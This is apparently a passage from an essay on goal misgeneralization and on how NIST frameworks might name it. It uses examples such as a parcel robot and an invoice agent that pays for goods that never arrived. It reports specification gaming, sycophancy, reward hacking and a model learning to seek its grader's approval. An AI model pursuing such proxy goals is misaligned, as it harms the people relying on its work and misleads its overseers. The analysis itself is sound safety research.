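The system simulates several courses of action with the transition model, scores the predicted results with the reward model, and takes the course with the best score. The agent PlaNet (2018) works roughly this way. If the system makes mistakes because its predictions are poor, a better transition model will help. But if the reward model gives the wrong states high scores, a better transition model makes the system more competent at reaching them. Ngo and colleagues conclude that measures that usually improve generalization may be useless or even harmful when the goal is wrong.

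The parcel robot can show when "harmful" is the right word. Let q be the share of trips on which the robot gets where it is heading, a the harm done by a parcel in the wrong place, and b the harm done when the robot stalls or falls. The average harm per trip is then

robot that heads for the desk: (1 − q)b

robot that heads for the entrance: qa + (1 − q)b = b + q(a − b)

A better map of the building raises q, which always reduces the harm done by the robot that heads for the desk. For the robot that heads for the entrance, a higher q increases the harm if a is greater than b and reduces it if a is smaller. If the parcels contain medicine, a might be 10 and b might be 1, and a map that raises q from 0.6 to 0.95 increases the harm from 6.4 to 9.55. If the parcels contain printer paper and the robot is heavy enough to injure somebody when it falls, a might be 1 and b might be 10, and the same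 map reduces the harm from 4.6 to 1.45.

The argument by Ngo and colleagues is sound on its own terms, but "harmful" applies only if competently reaching the wrong place is worse than breaking down. A robustness test wouldn't detect that difference. The robot that heads for the entrance delivers nothing to an upstairs desk whichever map it uses, so its delivery score stays at zero while the harm from lost medicine rises by half.

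The argument is less secure for the many systems in which a single network does everything, because nobody can point to the part that contains the goal. Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far such networks plan toward goals. More capability may also help a system find the intended goal during training, and make matters worse only once it has settled on a different one. For example, when Mishra and colleagues made A the correct answer to every training question, the larger Qwen models kept their accuracy.

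Systems with faulty rewards provide some evidence that greater capability can make a wrong goal more harmful. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a study by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents departed further from the intended goal than less capable ones, sometimes very suddenly. These agents had misspecified rewards and had not misgeneralized, but like agents that misgeneralize, they combined growing skill with a wrong goal.

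Langosco and colleagues draw an analogy with humans, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants but who tend to care more about proxies such as food and love. The analogy fits Ngo's argument rather well, since modern knowledge has made people much better at getting food and love without having more children. It is limited, though, because evolution is a very different process from training a network.

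The arithmetic also depends on the claim about severity. The argument by Langosco and colleagues about arbitrarily bad states is convincing for the worst case but much less so for the typical one. In the experiments, the wrong destinations were a wall, the corner of a maze and a pile of useless keys. A malfunctioning control system in a chemical plant could cause an accident far worse than any of these outcomes.

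Hadshar found no real-world harm from goal misgeneralization, and all her examples came from demonstrations. She adds that a system whose wrong goal makes it visibly incompetent is unlikely to be deployed. That is reassuring only about systems whose failures are visible. The parcel robot and the invoice agent had perfect records when they went into service, so no one would have thought to hold them back. Her review is also three years old. Højmark and colleagues have since tested o3 snapshots and found signs of a learned preference for the grader's approval in a leading developer's own training run, though a faulty grader may have been partly responsible.

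Severity is therefore a good reason to watch systems with wide powers closely, whatever goes wrong with them. The difference in repairs is the better reason for a separate entry:

| Repair | If the system has lost skill | If it has the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Train on more varied surroundings | Usually helps | May add skill and leave the goal alone |
| Improve its predictions about the world | Usually helps | Can increase the harm |
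| Train on cases that separate the goal from the proxy | Helps little | Usually helps, if someone knows the proxy |
| Block harmful actions or shut the system down | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

As the last row shows, a company can act before it decides whether a wrong goal is a robustness failure, because NIST's instructions for overriding or deactivating a system (Manage 2.4) apply to any outcome inconsistent with the intended use.

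### What NIST's documents call it

NIST came close to naming the problem in its generative AI profile, a companion to the framework for systems that produce text, images and other content. The draft of April 29, 2024, as reproduced in Holistic AI's *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles* (2024), lists "misalignment or misspecification of goals and/or desired outcomes" among its risks. "Misspecification" would cover a faulty reward, and "misalignment" could cover a wrong goal that a system learned from a correct reward. But the phrase is one item in the long definition of "Human-AI Configuration", a category that also includes over-reliance on AI, deceptive behavior by AI systems and people's emotional entanglement with chatbots.

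The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected to this placement. In *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (June 1, 2024), it asked NIST to add a separate category called "Misalignment", arguing that such risks need their own measurements and precautions and can arise without any human interaction. The invoice agent illustrates the second point, since it would pay for missing goods even if nobody ever spoke to it. MIRI's description includes systems that optimize for proxies that performed well in training but diverge in deployment, and it links to the papers by Langosco and Shah and their colleagues.

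MIRI's proposed definition of misalignment is too broad on its own to separate wrong goals from failures of capability. It covers any case in which a system's "objectives, actions, or behaviors" fail to match human values, intentions or expectations, which would include a robot falling down the stairs. MIRI partly fixes this by adding that the risks in its category do not come from a lack of capabilities. Its suggested glossary has an entry for a badly defined goal but none for a wrong goal learned from a good definition, so an organization using it would still have had trouble naming the invoice agent's fault.

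Some of the actions MIRI proposed would have been useful whatever the problem was called. One was a warning system that detects when people use an AI system in a new domain where earlier assumptions may no longer hold, such as the parcel robot's new building. Another was advice not to assume that a risk is small because it is difficult to measure.

NIST did not create the category in the final profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), published that July. The profile lists twelve risks, none of them about what a system has learned to pursue. NIST kept Human-AI Configuration but dropped the words about goals and deceptive behavior. The remaining text concerns people, who may trust a system too much or too little, treat it as human or grow attached to it. In a footnote, NIST suggests one possible way of grouping the twelve risks, which puts Human-AI Configuration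 under misuse by humans rather than malfunction, where a wrong goal would have been even harder to find.

NIST may have made the deletion because it limited the profile to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. The coin and maze experiments, by then two years old, provided some evidence, but most of it came from agents that play games. Gopher's needless question about "6 + 2" was an example from a language model, but not a very alarming one. NIST could reasonably have considered the evidence for generative AI too thin. It said that future revisions might add risks.

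The clearest wording is in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026), which divides the new risks of agents into three groups: attacks with malicious data, models with planted backdoors, and models that nobody has tampered with but that still threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity. Its examples of the last group are models that "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving its purpose. "Otherwise pursue misaligned objectives" could also cover goal misgeneralization.

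However, a security entry covers a wrong goal only when the goal endangers information or computer systems. An agent that deleted another team's files to free up storage would qualify. The parcel robot certainly wouldn't, and the invoice agent probably wouldn't either, since it uses its own access, keeps accurate records and leaves every system running while it pays for goods that never came.

NIST might still bring these ideas together. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that the most common position in the responses, shared by Amazon, Microsoft and several industry groups, was to extend existing guidance, including the AI RMF, with additions for agents. These additions would be a natural place for an entry on wrong goals, which could refer to robustness and security without belonging entirely to either.

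In October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, by NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, defined an incident by an agent's significant "uninstructed actions". The standard is therefore the operator's instructions rather than the system's performance.

### Telling a wrong goal from lost skill

A separate entry is useful only if people can tell what belongs in it, and Hadshar doubts that they reliably can. She argues that observers see a system's behavior but not its inner workings, so they cannot show conclusively which goal it has learned, or whether it has learned one at all. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher she interviewed, suggested that a system in such an experiment may simply be following the wrong heuristic, and that "goal misgeneralization" is partly shorthand. Hadshar interviewed only researchers who work on existential risk, so this doubt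 comes from people inclined to take the problem seriously.

Her other argument is that a wrong goal often looks like lost skill. She gives the example of a network that learned from its training images to classify tumors photographed beside a ruler as malignant. On more varied images, it fails to recognize malignant tumors. It could be described as a competent detector of rulers or an incompetent detector of cancer, and either way it would fail to do what the hospital needs.

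Sycophancy, in which a language model flatters its users, is even harder to classify. MIRI gives it as an example of misalignment. Ngo and colleagues describe one version as exploiting human raters' biases for reward, which would make the objective misspecified. Hadshar also considers that explanation, but elsewhere thinks models are probably imitating text they trained on. These accounts could all be true, whether of different models or of the same one.

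The formal definitions from Langosco's team and Shah's can be used even though observers see only behavior, because neither requires anyone to find a goal inside the system. Seeing only behavior does limit what a positive result means. Shah and colleagues' definition also suggests a test for the ruler network, in which the hospital trains it briefly on images without rulers. If it soon diagnoses those well, it already had most of the skill and was relying on the wrong feature. If it needs as much training as a new network, it never learned to recognize cancer, which is a capability failure. The test is useful because either result is possible, but the hospital would need to specify how much training counts as brief.

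Langosco and colleagues concede that failures of capability and failures of goal are hard to separate in systems that learn from labeled examples. They think the separation is clearer in reinforcement learning, where capability roughly means understanding how the environment works and the goal corresponds to what earns reward. But their approach doesn't naturally fit groups of agents. This gap is awkward now that NIST's description of agent systems includes ones with several sub-agents, each of which might behave sensibly while the group produces a result nobody intended.

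Uncertainty about which reward a system is pursuing comes in two kinds, a distinction Langosco and colleagues take from Amin and Singh's work on inferring rewards from observed behavior. Some rewards can't be told apart because they always lead to the same choices. A robot that earns one point per parcel and a robot that earns ten will behave identically everywhere, so the difference doesn't matter to anyone who uses them. Other rewards, such as one for delivery to the desk and one for delivery to the entrance, lead to the same choices only in the situations observed so far. New situations can show which of these the robot is pursuing, and this second kind of uncertainty is the one that matters for safety.

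Recent tests of this kind are more demanding than the ones Hadshar reviewed. Brown and Young predicted most of their maze agents' held-back choices, which they could not have done with a loose description written after the fact. Højmark and colleagues changed a model's behavior by changing what it believed about its grader. A model following a fixed heuristic such as "always cut corners" would not have responded to that change. Neither result is conclusive, because Santos-Grueiro's limits on what tests can identify still apply.

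But "conclusively" is too high a standard, and nobody applies it when diagnosing a loss of skill. That diagnosis can also be mistaken. The Atari agent on its ladder would have looked stuck to anyone who didn't know its reward was faulty. NIST's definition of validation requires objective evidence, not certainty.

Mistaking a wrong goal for lost skill can do more harm than the reverse. If engineers mistake lost skill for a wrong goal, they spend some money moving reception desks around, and the system stays clumsy for a while longer. If they mistake a wrong goal for lost skill, they will probably make the system more capable, which increases the harm whenever pursuing the wrong goal competently is worse than breaking down. For a system that handles money or medicine, it makes sense to check for a wrong goal before improving its skill.

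The invoice company can easily do this by requiring the agent to enter the quantity received before making each payment, and then sending it another 50 undelivered orders. An agent that enters "zero" and pays anyway has read the receiving report correctly, which rules out the skeptic's suggestion that it can't understand one. But it might not have learned that non-delivery is a reason to withhold payment. Training it on a few dozen examples would show how close it was to learning that. If those examples were enough to teach it, the company could write "wrong goal" in the register with some confidence.
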